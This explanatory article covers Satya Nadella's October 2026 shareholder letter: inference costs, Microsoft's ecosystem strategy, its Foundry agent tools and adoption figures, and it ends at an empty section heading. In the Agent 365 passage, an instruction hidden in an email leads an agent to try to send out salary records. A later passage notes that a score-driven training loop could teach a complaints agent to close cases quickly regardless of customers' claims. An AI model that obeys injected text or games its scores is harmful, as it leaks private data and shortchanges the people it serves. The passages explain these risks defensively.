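# Microsoft's plans for its AI ecosystem and infrastructure in Satya Nadella's October 2026 shareholder letter

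## What is the letter, and what does it say?

Microsoft is an American technology company that sells software, rents out computing from its data centres and, increasingly, sells artificial intelligence. Satya Nadella, its chairman and chief executive, writes an annual letter to shareholders. His October 2026 letter covers fiscal year 2026 (FY26), which ran from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. He sets out plans to get more outside developers and companies to build on Microsoft's AI technology, to add computing capacity, and to lower the cost of getting a useful result from an AI system. The plans are based on the claim that an AI program costs its maker real money every time it runs, whereas an ordinary program costs almost nothing per use.

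### Publication and legal weight

A shareholder letter is a chief executive's account of the year, written in ordinary prose for the people who own the company. Microsoft describes Nadella's as a look back at the past year's progress and a statement of priorities for the future. Nadella addressed Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) to colleagues, customers and partners as well as shareholders. VentureBeat, in *What enterprises can take away from Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella’s shareholder letter*, recommended it to people who choose technology for large companies, as a help in planning their own systems. Those readers have, if anything, more reason to read the 2026 letter, since much of it concerns what customers will be willing to pay for.

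The 2026 letter was public by 22 October, when the Indian weekly Open Magazine reported on it in *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026). A day earlier, Microsoft had filed its proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on (Bishop, *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, 2026). Microsoft's investor page, *Annual Meeting* (2026), provides the proxy statement and the 2026 annual report, and lists 8 December as the date of the online shareholders' meeting.

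The quotations from the 2026 letter below come from press reports, not from Microsoft's own text, so individual words may not be exact. Most are from a story by the Indian news agency ANI, which Times of Oman ran on 23 October as *Microsoft working to reduce AI costs, expand ecosystem as global adoption rises* (2026). For example, ANI quotes Nadella as confident in the returns on "my investments", which is an odd phrase for the head of a listed company and quite possibly an error for "our investments".

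The letter is separate from Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US securities law requires the company to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Microsoft says in a notice on its investor website that the information there is unaudited unless marked otherwise, that the fuller regulatory filings take precedence, and that it accepts no duty to update anything. On its July 2026 earnings call, it similarly warned that forecasts reflect current expectations and that actual results could differ materially. Microsoft wrote these notices for web pages and calls, but the plans in the letter are forecasts of the same kind. American law forbids a company to mislead investors about facts that matter to them, in a letter as much as in a filing, so a false revenue figure would be a serious matter, but a sincere expectation that later proves wrong generally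 would not.

In ANI's account, Nadella gives no sum of money, date or price for any of his plans. He writes that Microsoft is adding capacity faster and cutting costs, but a shareholder would probably struggle to show a year later that the company had failed to do so. Microsoft gives spending forecasts that can be checked against results on its quarterly earnings calls. The letter is better evidence of what Nadella wants investors and customers to judge the company by.

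### How Microsoft earns money from AI

Azure is Microsoft's cloud business. Companies rent computing, storage and other services from it instead of buying and running their own machines. A start-up can rent specialised chips for as long as it needs them to train an AI model, and a bank can do the same to run a model on its own records. Azure long predates the current wave of AI, and much of what it rents out has nothing to do with AI.

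Foundry is an Azure service for customers who prefer not to manage chips themselves. They choose an AI model from Microsoft or another developer and build software around it. That software may be an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and uses other programs to do so. Customers typically pay according to how much text or other data the model processes.

Microsoft also makes Copilot, an AI assistant it sells to businesses mainly as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an addition to Word, Excel, Outlook and the rest of its office software. Copilot is usually sold by the seat, a paid subscription for one user. In the letter, Nadella counts Copilot among the company's "first-party products", the industry's term for what a platform owner makes and sells under its own name.

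Who bears the cost of running the AI depends on what the customer pays for. A company that rents chips on Azure pays for them whether or not its model does anything useful, and a Foundry customer pays more as its software does more. A flat-price Copilot subscription costs the same whether an employee asks one question a week or two hundred, and Microsoft pays for the computing. If running AI becomes cheaper, Microsoft keeps the saving on that subscription unless it lowers the price. Foundry customers may get some of the saving, depending on how hard Microsoft has to compete.

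### Tokens, inference and marginal cost

Developers first train an AI model, a long and expensive computation that sets the model's internal numbers. Running the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, small pieces of text that in English average a little less than a word. To produce an answer, it processes the tokens of the request, then computes new tokens one at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next, until the answer is complete. Every token uses some electricity and time on an expensive chip, so sellers of AI models usually bill by the token.

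Marginal cost, in economics, is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a company spends a fixed amount *F* on developing a program, that customers use it *n* times, and that each use costs the company *c*. The average cost of a use is then

*F*/*n* + *c*.

For a word processor on the customer's own computer, *c* is practically zero, so the average cost per use keeps falling toward zero as more people use the program. Software that runs on the seller's servers costs a little per use. This falling average cost is the main reason successful software companies have been so profitable. With AI, *c* is the cost of inference, and the average cost per use cannot fall below it, however many customers a company has.

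In a hypothetical example, a subscription brings in $20 a month per seat, and a simple question costs the seller one cent to answer. An employee who asks 400 questions a month costs the seller $4, which leaves $16. If the same employee instead gives whole tasks to an agent, each task might cost 50 cents, because the agent reads a folder of documents, looks something up, drafts, checks the draft and starts again, often rereading everything so far at each step. Sixty tasks a month would cost $30, so the seller would lose $10 on this heavy user.

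Nadella had made this point before the letter, in a long June 2026 interview with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. According to *微软CEO深度访谈*, a Chinese-language report of the interview by 卜, Nadella said that agents calling on a company's data around the clock drive up the marginal cost of computing, so software sellers will have to charge for usage as well as per seat. He had no doubt that the business was moving in this direction.

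### Nadella's argument

The letter, as ANI reports it, starts from this change in costs. Nadella writes that "Super Intelligence" is changing every organisation's inputs and outputs, and that inference is making marginal cost a vital factor in the economics of software. Superintelligence usually means an AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Nadella uses the term more loosely, for something already moving from experiment to broad adoption, so he evidently includes the AI that businesses are buying now.

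He concludes from this that "customers will increasingly measure the cost of tokens against the outcomes they produce". He calls this measure the "cost-to-outcome" frontier and writes that Microsoft is working to optimise it. In economics, a frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, which here means the least a customer can spend for a result of a given quality. Open Magazine describes an outcome as employees' time saved, a better service or a better decision, which are much harder to count than tokens.

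Nadella joins the two claims with "As a result", but the second does not quite follow from the first. When the seller's marginal cost rises, a buyer who pays a flat fee has no reason to count tokens until the seller passes that cost on. The prediction therefore also depends on companies changing how they charge for AI, as Nadella had forecast in June. For customers who already pay by the token, for instance on Foundry, the prediction holds without that change.

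Nadella then turns to Microsoft's ecosystem, the outside developers, partners and customers who build products on its platform. He points to the company's broad range of technology and its habit of putting platform and partners first. He writes that Microsoft is building a "frontier ecosystem" in which others can create "more value on top of and through the ecosystem than is captured inside", meaning that outsiders should together gain more from the platform than Microsoft does. He ties this to a hope that the economic value of AI will reach countries and communities as well as companies.

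Nadella writes that Microsoft is investing in infrastructure both to supply a diverse set of customers and to power its own products, such as Copilot. It is putting capacity into service faster, raising efficiency and reducing costs across its technology, with the aim of supporting customers' growth and delivering long-term value to shareholders. Those two aims can conflict, because a dollar saved on inference can go into lower prices or into profit, and nothing in ANI's quotations commits Microsoft to a split. Nadella's promise to cut the cost of AI is therefore not a promise to cut prices, although competition may well force some cuts.

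Last, he is confident that the investments will pay off in the long run, because of the demand Microsoft sees and the efficiencies it is achieving. He adds that confidence begins with discipline about what the company builds and for whom. In the passages that ANI reports, he gives no rate of return or time frame. Danielle Criste, Microsoft's director of investor relations, made a similar statement to the Associated Press in July. Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, quotes her as "very confident in the long-term return on these investments" because of demand, growing product use and efficiency.

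Much of the rest had also appeared by the summer. Nadella was already talking of a "frontier ecosystem" in June, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, where he described Microsoft as the provider of a platform on which other people create more value. The phrase about cost and outcome appears in the annual results that Microsoft (2026) released on 29 July, where Nadella spoke of "advancing the frontier on the cost-to-outcome curve". A reader who had followed the company would have found little new in the October letter, which organizes these ideas into a single argument.

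### The figures, and what changed since 2025

Nadella supports the argument with Microsoft's FY26 results. According to Times of Oman, he reports revenue of $331.8 billion, up 18% from the year before, and operating income (profit from running the business before interest and tax) of $155.2 billion, up 21%. Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and online products such as Microsoft 365 for businesses, brought in $214.4 billion, up 27%. Azure grew 41% and passed $100 billion for the first time. Microsoft 365 Copilot passed 30 million paid seats.

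The October 2025 letter, titled "Thinking in decades, executing in quarters", gave the corresponding results for fiscal year 2025. Telecomlive, an Indian trade publication, reported the main results, and Techzine's *Nadella positions Microsoft as the AI do-it-all company* gives the same Azure figures.

| | FY25 (2025 letter) | FY26 (2026 letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $281.7 billion, up 15% | $331.8 billion, up 18% |
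| Operating income | $128.5 billion, up 17% | $155.2 billion, up 21% |
| Azure revenue | over $75 billion, up 34% | over $100 billion, up 41% |

Growth accelerated on every line. A rise of 41% on a base of more than $75 billion would put Azure's revenue at about $106 billion or more, if Microsoft counted the same things in both years. The company had not been publishing a dollar figure for Azure every quarter, but was to start with its results on 28 October, according to *Microsoft earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Operating income also grew faster than revenue, so Microsoft kept about 46.8 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, up from 45.6 cents the year before. Rising inference costs had evidently not reduced the profitability of the company as a whole. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accountants spread the cost of data centres and chips over the years they are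 used, and most of the cost of the newest ones has not yet been deducted from profits.

Operating income is also a better guide than net income. Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026) reports net income of $133.7 billion for the year, up 31%, but this includes gains and losses on Microsoft's stakes in other companies. In the last quarter of the year, net income rose 31% including the investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and 22% excluding it.

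None of these numbers directly measures Microsoft's AI business. Azure's total includes ordinary computing and storage, and Microsoft Cloud revenue includes many subscriptions that customers would have without Copilot. Copilot's 30 million seats come closest, but they count what employers have bought, which may differ a lot from what employees use. The figures are good evidence for Nadella's claim of strong demand, but they cannot show whether customers are getting outcomes worth the tokens they use, which is the test he says customers will apply.

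Nadella's 2025 letter had a different emphasis. It began with the company's fiftieth year and "the AI platform shift", which was remaking every layer of computing technology, and Nadella wrote that it was difficult to run today's products at full scale while building their successors. A summary that Microsoft generated with Copilot covers mainly record results, infrastructure and the spread of Copilot across industries, followed by security, quality and responsible AI. Techzine read the letter as showing that Microsoft wanted to be the one-stop shop for AI at work. Judging by press accounts, the 2026 letter takes the shift as given and focuses on the cost of each use and who gains from it.

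Some of that contrast may come from the reporting. Journalists quote what is new, so their not mentioning security is poor evidence that Nadella left it out of the letter. His shift towards cost is better supported, because he also made it in the July results and in an essay that December. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he advised firms in the essay to ask how much intelligence a task is worth before they pick a model for it.

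## Why does Nadella want others to earn more from the platform than Microsoft does?

Nadella hopes others will build more value on the ecosystem "than is captured inside." He is restating a test that people in the software business attribute to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, under which a product becomes a platform once the businesses that depend on it together earn more from it than its owner does. Nadella has commercial reasons for reviving the idea, and since June 2026 he has also offered a political one.

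### The Gates test

The attribution to Gates rests on a recollection by Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and former Facebook executive. He said Gates once told him and his colleagues that Facebook's platform would succeed when the participants' economic value exceeded the platform's own. In Chamath Archive's *A Platform’s Economic Model* (2018), which records the remark, Palihapitiya first states the comparison backwards and then corrects himself, so the wording is probably not Gates's. He added that Microsoft had met the standard because all the businesses in "the Windows world" were together worth more than Microsoft, but he gave no figures. Ben Thompson called the idea "The Bill Gates Line" in the title of an article, which he discussed on Stratechery's *Exponent Podcast* (2018). Thompson was distinguishing platforms from aggregators, which are companies such as Google that attract the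 customers themselves and so can dictate terms to suppliers.

Suppose a platform and everything built on it earn *V* in a year, and the owner's share is *s*. The owner earns *sV* and everyone else earns (1 − *s*)*V*, so the platform passes the test if *s* is below one half, however much the owner earns. An owner who takes 20% of $500 billion earns $100 billion and passes, while one who takes 80% of $50 billion earns $40 billion and fails. So an owner can want others to earn more for purely selfish reasons, if taking a smaller share makes the total grow enough.

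### The June essay

Nadella made this case more fully in "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", an essay he posted on X and his personal blog on 14 June 2026. "Frontier" here means the most capable AI models. The essay drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. Climateer Investing's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces most of the text.

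Nadella's argument starts with how AI differs from earlier software. A spreadsheet learns nothing from the accountant who uses it, but Nadella writes that AI models can "continuously absorb the expertise of humans and organizations and commoditize it", which means turning what one firm knows into something anyone can buy. Suppose an insurer is unusually good at spotting false claims. Its staff spend a year correcting a model's mistakes, the model's maker trains the next version on those corrections, and competing insurers rent that version at the same price. The insurer has lost its advantage even though nobody has taken a document. This might take less than a year, since Nadella said in a joint podcast interview that month, Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), that a model needs to see only a few samples to understand what is novel about something.

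The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier put a more extreme version to Nadella, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*. Patel imagined copies of one model learning every job in the economy and pooling what they learned. The company with the leading model would then gain enormously, and the pooled experience would keep improving its model.

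Nadella then turns from firms to politics. If only a few models gained all the value, he writes, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies while the GDP figures looked fine. The comparison is apt because a country's output can rise while particular towns and trades lose heavily, and the people who lose can vote. But it fits less well on concentration, since outsourcing spread production over many competing suppliers, whereas Nadella fears that a few models will take all the value. He does not say who would refuse to tolerate that outcome, or how.

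Nadella made the same case to the Wall Street Journal a week later, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*. In December's *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) welcomed the debate about how fast to develop stronger models safely, but compared advancing them without making them economically useful to building a "railroad to nowhere".

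### The remedy, and how well it would work

Nadella's remedy is for every firm to own AI capability, which he calls "token capital", alongside its "human capital", the knowledge and judgment of its people. He expects people to become more valuable as AI improves, because they set the goals and notice what matters. A firm would write private evals, which are tests that score a model on results the firm cares about. It would also use reinforcement learning, in which models attempt the firm's tasks in a private environment and learn from their scores, and it would make its knowledge searchable. Each improved way of working would leave better records to train on, a loop Nadella calls a "hill climbing machine".

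Nadella gave an example in a Stanford University class, which 许 reported in *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*. Microsoft's software could observe how a company's human resources department actually brings in new employees, then generate tests from what it observed. That company would own the data, the model, the records and the results.

The essay includes a test of a firm's control, which is whether the firm can replace the general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its own system. At Microsoft's developer conference in June, Nadella presented an example from Land O'Lakes, the American dairy cooperative. He told Latent Space that a large OpenAI model did a task first, and a far smaller model then did better using records of that work. In this example the customer gained expertise from the general model, which is the reverse of what Nadella fears.

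The severity of the danger depends on what model makers can learn from their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have long said that by default they do not train on business customers' data. A company that trusts those terms has less to fear than the essay suggests. Private evals also cannot protect knowledge that a whole profession shares. A model maker can hire experienced lawyers or underwriters to write training exercises, and no single firm's precautions would stop it. The remedy protects only knowledge specific to one company, and many companies may not have much of it.

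A loss to a firm also isn't always a loss to society. If models made good claims-handling cheap, the insurer in the example would suffer, but its policyholders might pay less. Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* raises a similar objection, that it might simply be progress if OpenAI and Anthropic served large companies better. Customers may also already be avoiding reliance on one supplier. In July Nadella said the number of Microsoft customers using models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. These customers could still be a minority if there were few to begin with, but their growth runs against the trend he warns of.

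The remedy would also make many firms more dependent on Microsoft. In an interview with Stratechery, Nadella agreed with Thompson that the deepest customisation was possible only with MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself. He later said customers could also adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and use it in Copilot. A firm that left Microsoft could take its tests and records, but it might have to repeat much of the training on another model.

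Several commentators noted that the argument serves Nadella's own interests. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, called the title sentence "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future". Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* describes him as protecting Microsoft's role as the place where companies keep and control their learning systems. Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, also points to self-interest but thinks Nadella is probably right. The argument needs more checking because it benefits Microsoft, but that benefit does not refute it.

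### Why a cloud company wants many customers

A firm that builds an agent on Azure pays for the computing that runs it, and usually for storage, databases and security as well. Microsoft told investors in July that Levi Strauss, the clothing company, is bringing more than 1,000 specialised agents onto one platform and uses OpenAI and Anthropic models through Foundry. If Levi's later switches to another developer's model in Foundry's catalogue, it will still be a Microsoft customer.

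Microsoft would be in a weaker position if a few model makers sold finished AI services to everyone, because those companies would be the main buyers of computing and large enough to push prices down or build their own data centres. Nadella told Stratechery that a large cloud business needs some big customers and "a massive long tail" of smaller ones, and cannot rely on "just a few model companies". He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own capacity over time, though they may keep renting some. Microsoft's mix of customers also affects where it builds. One giant site in Texas might suit a single model maker, but Nadella wants capacity spread around the United States and the world.

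Nadella had expressed another doubt about such buyers well before the essay. He said on an October 2024 earnings call, which Lockwood quotes in *Satya Nadella*, that if Microsoft's only AI customers were people training large models, the company would still be waiting for real demand. A start-up can spend its investors' money on training for years, but that spending lasts only if somebody eventually pays for what the models do. A retailer that pays for an agent out of its sales is a safer customer. Microsoft has therefore turned away some AI laboratories that wanted to rent chips, giving up what Nadella calls "easy money".

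Nadella said in June that Microsoft's infrastructure business was close to making more total profit in dollars than its traditionally high-margin products. A smaller percentage margin on a much larger volume of sales can bring in more money, as in the Gates test.

If the model makers did take most of the value, Microsoft would still get some of it, because it owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment for the quarter to June, and Nadella told Thompson that "every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well". But he played down the company's role as an investor, calling Microsoft an operating company for which investment was "more of an accident".

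### What would show that partners earn more?

Testing the letter's claim requires deciding what counts as value. Revenue is the easiest measure and probably the most misleading. If a consultancy charges a client $1,000 for an AI system and pays Microsoft $600 of that for Azure, the consultancy has more revenue than Microsoft. But after paying its suppliers, the consultancy has at most $400 left, while Microsoft has $600 less whatever it pays for electricity, equipment and other companies' models, so either could have more left.

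Profit would be a stricter measure. Market value, which Palihapitiya seems to have had in mind for Windows, would also reflect investors' expectations about the future. None of these measures includes what customers gain, such as hours saved, although Nadella's phrase "on top of and through the ecosystem" is broad enough to cover those gains.

Working out how much of a company's earnings to attribute to Microsoft's platform is harder still. A software company that sells through Azure might have earned nearly as much on Amazon's cloud, and only the difference is due to Microsoft. Nadella told Latent Space that Adobe and Autodesk built on Windows, and that Nvidia built CUDA, its software for general computing on graphics chips, on top of Microsoft's DirectX graphics technology. He joked that he "got the short end of that". Nvidia has made a vast fortune from AI, but most of the data centres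 that use its chips run Linux, a rival to Windows, so it is unclear how much of that fortune should count as value created on Microsoft's platform.

A proper test would therefore estimate how much more partners earn, after paying their suppliers, than they would have without Microsoft's platform, and compare that gain with Microsoft's own earnings from the platform. It would cover AI separately and follow the same partners for several years, since a large total can hide many partners who are worse off. The results that ANI quotes from the letter include no figure for partners. In past years Microsoft has promoted estimates of how much revenue partners take in for each dollar of Microsoft revenue, which it paid the market research firm IDC to produce. These estimates compare revenue, so they have the same weakness as the consultancy example. They can show that a large partner business exists,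 but not that partners keep more than Microsoft does.

### When the platform owner is also a competitor

Microsoft builds some of the products its partners might want to sell, including Copilot. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft would concentrate its own agents on coding, security and knowledge work, which he described as three massive domains where spending on tokens makes sense. An outside developer that chooses one of these domains for the same reason will compete with the company that supplies its computing.

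One of the owner's advantages in that contest is that it can sell products in bundles. Nadella defends bundling AI products on the grounds that a customer with an agent soon needs to secure it, monitor it and give it a sealed-off place to run, and would otherwise have to look for each separately. Bundles are convenient for the customer, but a partner could sell every item on his list. Hardcore Software's *208. Ultimate Guide to Platforms* also stresses that platforms change over time. Next year's bundle may therefore include what a partner sells today.

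Microsoft also has an advantage over its customers when computing capacity is scarce. Thompson reminded Nadella that in January 2026, when Azure's growth fell just short of expectations, Microsoft said it had given more capacity to its own research and applications. He suggested that Microsoft would keep putting its own higher-margin products first, and Nadella began his reply, "Yeah, and also research compute." Thompson then said an Azure customer might conclude, "I'm competing against my supplier". Nadella answered that Azure's business customers were the ones Microsoft least wanted to disappoint, and that it had turned some AI laboratories away partly to protect them. That should reassure a bank more than a start-up whose product resembles Copilot, because the start-up competes with Microsoft directly.

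Nadella's general answer to the conflict is that successful platform owners have always sold their own products too, as Microsoft did on Windows, and that these "should not be a limiter to other people achieving that same success". Windows is a mixed precedent. Adobe and Autodesk prospered on it, but US courts found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by acting against Netscape, whose web browser ran on Windows.

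Microsoft also points to its openness to other companies' models. It is building its products so that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, stays separate from any one model family. Nadella told Thompson that customers would be able to use their own models in every Microsoft product, and said that Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks, already worked with several models. Thompson added a note to the published interview saying that he could find no documentation of Cowork running on anything but Anthropic's models. Even if Microsoft keeps its promise, being able to change the model inside Copilot mainly helps model makers and the customers who choose between them, and does little for a company selling a rival to Copilot.

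The Work IQ service does more for such a company because it lets agents consult the emails, meetings and documents that a business keeps in Microsoft 365. Nadella says these were previously captive to Microsoft's own applications. With this access, a competing agent could draw on much of the same information as Copilot. Nadella expects to charge for it by usage, so a competitor's costs would depend partly on a price that Microsoft sets.

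## What does Microsoft offer developers and partners?

A firm building an AI agent needs a model, software that lets the model act, access to a company's data, and a way to stop the agent from doing things it shouldn't. Microsoft sells all of these, mostly through Foundry, and a firm can buy some of them from Microsoft and the rest elsewhere. Microsoft also owns GitHub, the website where many programmers store and review code. It relies on resellers, consultancies and software companies to bring its products to customers.

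### The parts of the platform

By July 2026 the Foundry catalogue held more than 11,000 models. Microsoft listed the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, along with its own MAI models. A firm that wants an agent to check invoices will probably test only a handful, so the main benefit is being able to try competing developers' models under one contract, with one bill and one set of security rules. The firm can also have a model chosen automatically by routing software, which Microsoft released in full in November 2025. At Build, its June developer conference, Microsoft said MAI models would also be available on three outside services, Fireworks AI, Baseten and OpenRouter, so developers won't need Foundry to use them.

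A model by itself only turns one piece of text into another. To make an agent, a developer adds a harness, which sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as a search of an order database. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished.

Foundry Agent Service runs this loop on Microsoft's computers. In its June update, Microsoft (2026) described sessions that run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and keep their files and their place in the task. A trial version of agent memory covered the current session, the individual user and procedures for doing a job. Microsoft also planned to let developers publish Foundry agents in Copilot and Teams, its program for chat and meetings. A small software company may care more about this option than about memory, because its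 customers' employees already use Teams.

Foundry is meant for people who write code. InfoQ (2026) cites Szymon Bochniak's comparison of Foundry with two simpler products, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, which let staff build agents with little or no programming. Teams move to Foundry when they need custom logic or closer links to their other software. Since October, they have also been able to start from Copilot's own harness, which Nadella told investors Microsoft was opening to Foundry customers, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

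An agent also needs facts that no model learned in training, such as this week's prices. Developers usually supply these by searching the company's records for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input. Microsoft now groups its services for this under the name Microsoft IQ. Besides Work IQ, the group includes Fabric IQ, for data in Microsoft's Fabric service for storing and analysing business data, and Foundry IQ, for other documents and applications. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Build 2026* explains that the newest, Web IQ, is a search service that returns passages for an agent to read. OpenAI buys Web IQ for use in ChatGPT, which competes with Microsoft's Copilot.

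Agent 365, the control system, keeps a registry of a company's agents and lets administrators monitor them, limit what they can access and see what they cost. Nadella's principle is to "separate intelligence from authority", which means that ordinary software outside the model checks each permission. For example, if an instruction hidden in an email leads the model to try to send out salary records, the attempt fails if the agent has no permission to open them. The method offers much less protection when an administrator has given an agent broad permissions to save time, because the harmful action may be one the agent is allowed to take.

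Some of these controls extend to competitors' agents. Nadella said in October that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Meta's Muse were adopting Microsoft Execution Containers, which restrict what an agent can do on Windows and other systems.

### How customers put the parts together

Levi Strauss gives its employees a single "Super Agent". Suppose a store manager asks it how many pairs of a certain style are in the warehouse. Software in Foundry identifies the type of question and passes it to a specialised agent. That agent looks up the answer in the company's live systems, such as SAP, which many large firms use to track stock and money. According to Microsoft, the agent works under the employee's own identity, so the manager sees only what she could have looked up herself, and Levi's doesn't have to keep a second copy of the data.

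Levi's chose to coordinate many agents with careful instructions instead of training a model on its own records, because it considered this more reliable and easier to expand. Its expertise is in instructions, routing rules and databases, most of which would still work with a different model. Levi's thus comes close to passing Nadella's test of whether a firm can replace the general model without losing what it knows. Leaving Azure would be harder, because Microsoft's software coordinates the agents.

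Bayer, the German chemicals and drugs company, took the opposite approach and trained Phi, a small Microsoft model, on the labels of its crop protection products, according to Microsoft's *Bayer brings agronomic expertise to the edge with Azure AI Foundry* (2025). Bayer's advisers had been spending hours reading long labels to work out what a farmer could use where. Early users reported that answering complex questions took under 30 seconds instead of days, and that their productivity rose by 5–10%. Both figures can be right only if such questions take up a small part of the working week. The figures also come from a Microsoft advertisement, and users often overestimate the time they save.

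Microsoft has since made this kind of training a product called Frontier Tuning, announced at Build. It applies reinforcement learning to a company's data and workflows while keeping the data within systems covered by the company's compliance rules. In an enthusiastic early review, *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026), human resources software analyst Josh Bersin suggests that a research department could have its own model, tuned on confidential data it uses every day. Bersin sells an assistant, Galileo, that customers can use inside Copilot, so he gains if companies adopt the idea.

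### Agents on GitHub

Programmers on GitHub propose a change to code by opening a pull request, which others review before accepting it. On the October call Nadella said that agents now open more than a third of GitHub's pull requests, and that the number they open had risen sixfold in six months. If people opened about as many in the spring as they do now, the agents' share then was only about 8%. In July Microsoft had used a looser measure, saying that one in three pull requests "involves an agent", which could include those that a person opens and an agent reviews.

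Every major coding agent works on GitHub, including those that compete with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. GitHub is a better example than Copilot of the platform Nadella describes, because developers can use it with whichever company's agent they like. Such a platform is also demanding to run, because agents can open pull requests around the clock. Nadella acknowledged that GitHub was working hard on reliability as this activity rose sharply. At the GitHub Universe conference on 28 October, the company described plans to add capacity and rebuild the core of the system.

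The share of pull requests that agents open doesn't measure how much useful programming they do, because a project's maintainers may reject a request or spend longer checking it than they would have spent writing the change. Microsoft also sells a product that does part of that checking, GitHub Advanced Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. Its revenue rose by more than 50% in a year.

### What Microsoft announced at Ignite

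On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) opened Ignite, its annual conference for people who run business technology, by repeating the letter's goal of a "frontier ecosystem", in which every organisation benefits from the best AI "while preserving what makes it unique". Nadella told the audience that developers were moving from writing individual programs to building "software factories" that produce them, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) reports.

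The most important news for builders was a set of Foundry tools for improving an agent after it goes into use, which Dotson (2026) describes in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*. A company first scores its agent on quality, safety, speed and cost to set a baseline. Its own experts then rate or comment on traces, the records of what the agent did at each step. The team changes the agent, tests it again and compares the scores with real results. If the new version does better, its scores become the next baseline. With some models, the company can also use its data for reinforcement learning, and Foundry supplies the computing.

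This is a commercial version of the learning loop from Nadella's June essay. It depends heavily on the scores. If an insurer scores its agent on how quickly it closes complaints, the loop will train the agent to close them quickly, whether or not customers get what they are owed. The experts' ratings are a partial safeguard, but Microsoft was still offering that feature only as a preview.

Microsoft also released Decision-1.1, a model for the small, frequent choices that software makes, such as which department should receive an email. It gives each answer a calibrated confidence score, meaning that about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain should be right. A developer can let the software act on confident answers and send the rest to a person or a larger model. More than 4,000 customers tried the previous version in its first month. Microsoft built the new one on Gemma 4, an open-weight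 model from Google, so it is relying on a competitor's technology, much as it encourages its customers to do. For programmers, Microsoft released MAI-Code-2 for demanding work and a cheaper version for everyday coding.

InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists other announcements about infrastructure, including the database HorizonDB, wider controls on agents' identities and costs, and a standalone Azure AI Gateway. Such a gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they use, so the company can log requests and cap spending in one place. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* (2026), David Giard, a developer who watched the keynote in Chicago, was struck most by how openly the presenters showed what agents cost. He saw the number of tokens used and their price in many demonstrations, and in one a presenter trained a model to use far fewer tokens. The letter had predicted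 that customers would start to count in this way, and Microsoft was now giving developers the tools to do it.

A company may find it harder to leave Microsoft IQ as it moves more of its knowledge there. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Hinchcliffe (2026) considers Microsoft IQ the conference's biggest bet and tells technology chiefs to decide who controls that knowledge and who may act on it.

### What the adoption figures show

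Microsoft published figures for the platform on its earnings calls of 29 July and 28 October.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry customers | 100,000 | over 120,000 |
| Foundry revenue, change on a year earlier | more than doubled | more than tripled |
| Customers using both Foundry and Fabric | over 17,000 | over 19,000 |
| Agents in the Agent 365 registry | nearly 40 million | over 50 million |

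Foundry's customer base grew by a fifth in three months, which is fast for a business product. But the total includes both banks that run thousands of agents and start-ups running their first test, each counted as one customer. Only about one in six Foundry customers also uses Fabric, so most have connected their agents either to data stored elsewhere or to little data at all.

The registry is even harder to interpret. In July its 40 million agents belonged to "tens of thousands of companies", an average of at least 400 per company. Some companies may well need that many, but it seems more likely that employees have made many simple agents and rarely use most of them.

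Revenue is better evidence that customers find Foundry useful, because they have to keep paying for it. Yet Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, attributed some of the October tripling to higher revenue per token and some to extra capacity that Microsoft had found for customers.

In October Nadella said that the number of customers building agents with several *models* had increased fivefold in a year. His July figure counted customers using several *providers*, so a firm that uses a large and a small OpenAI model counts only in the October figure. Revenue from open-source models on Foundry rose tenfold, which is a stronger sign that customers are looking beyond the best-known developers, although Microsoft gave no starting figure.

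All of these figures describe Microsoft's customers and Microsoft's sales, not what partners earn.

### How partners earn money

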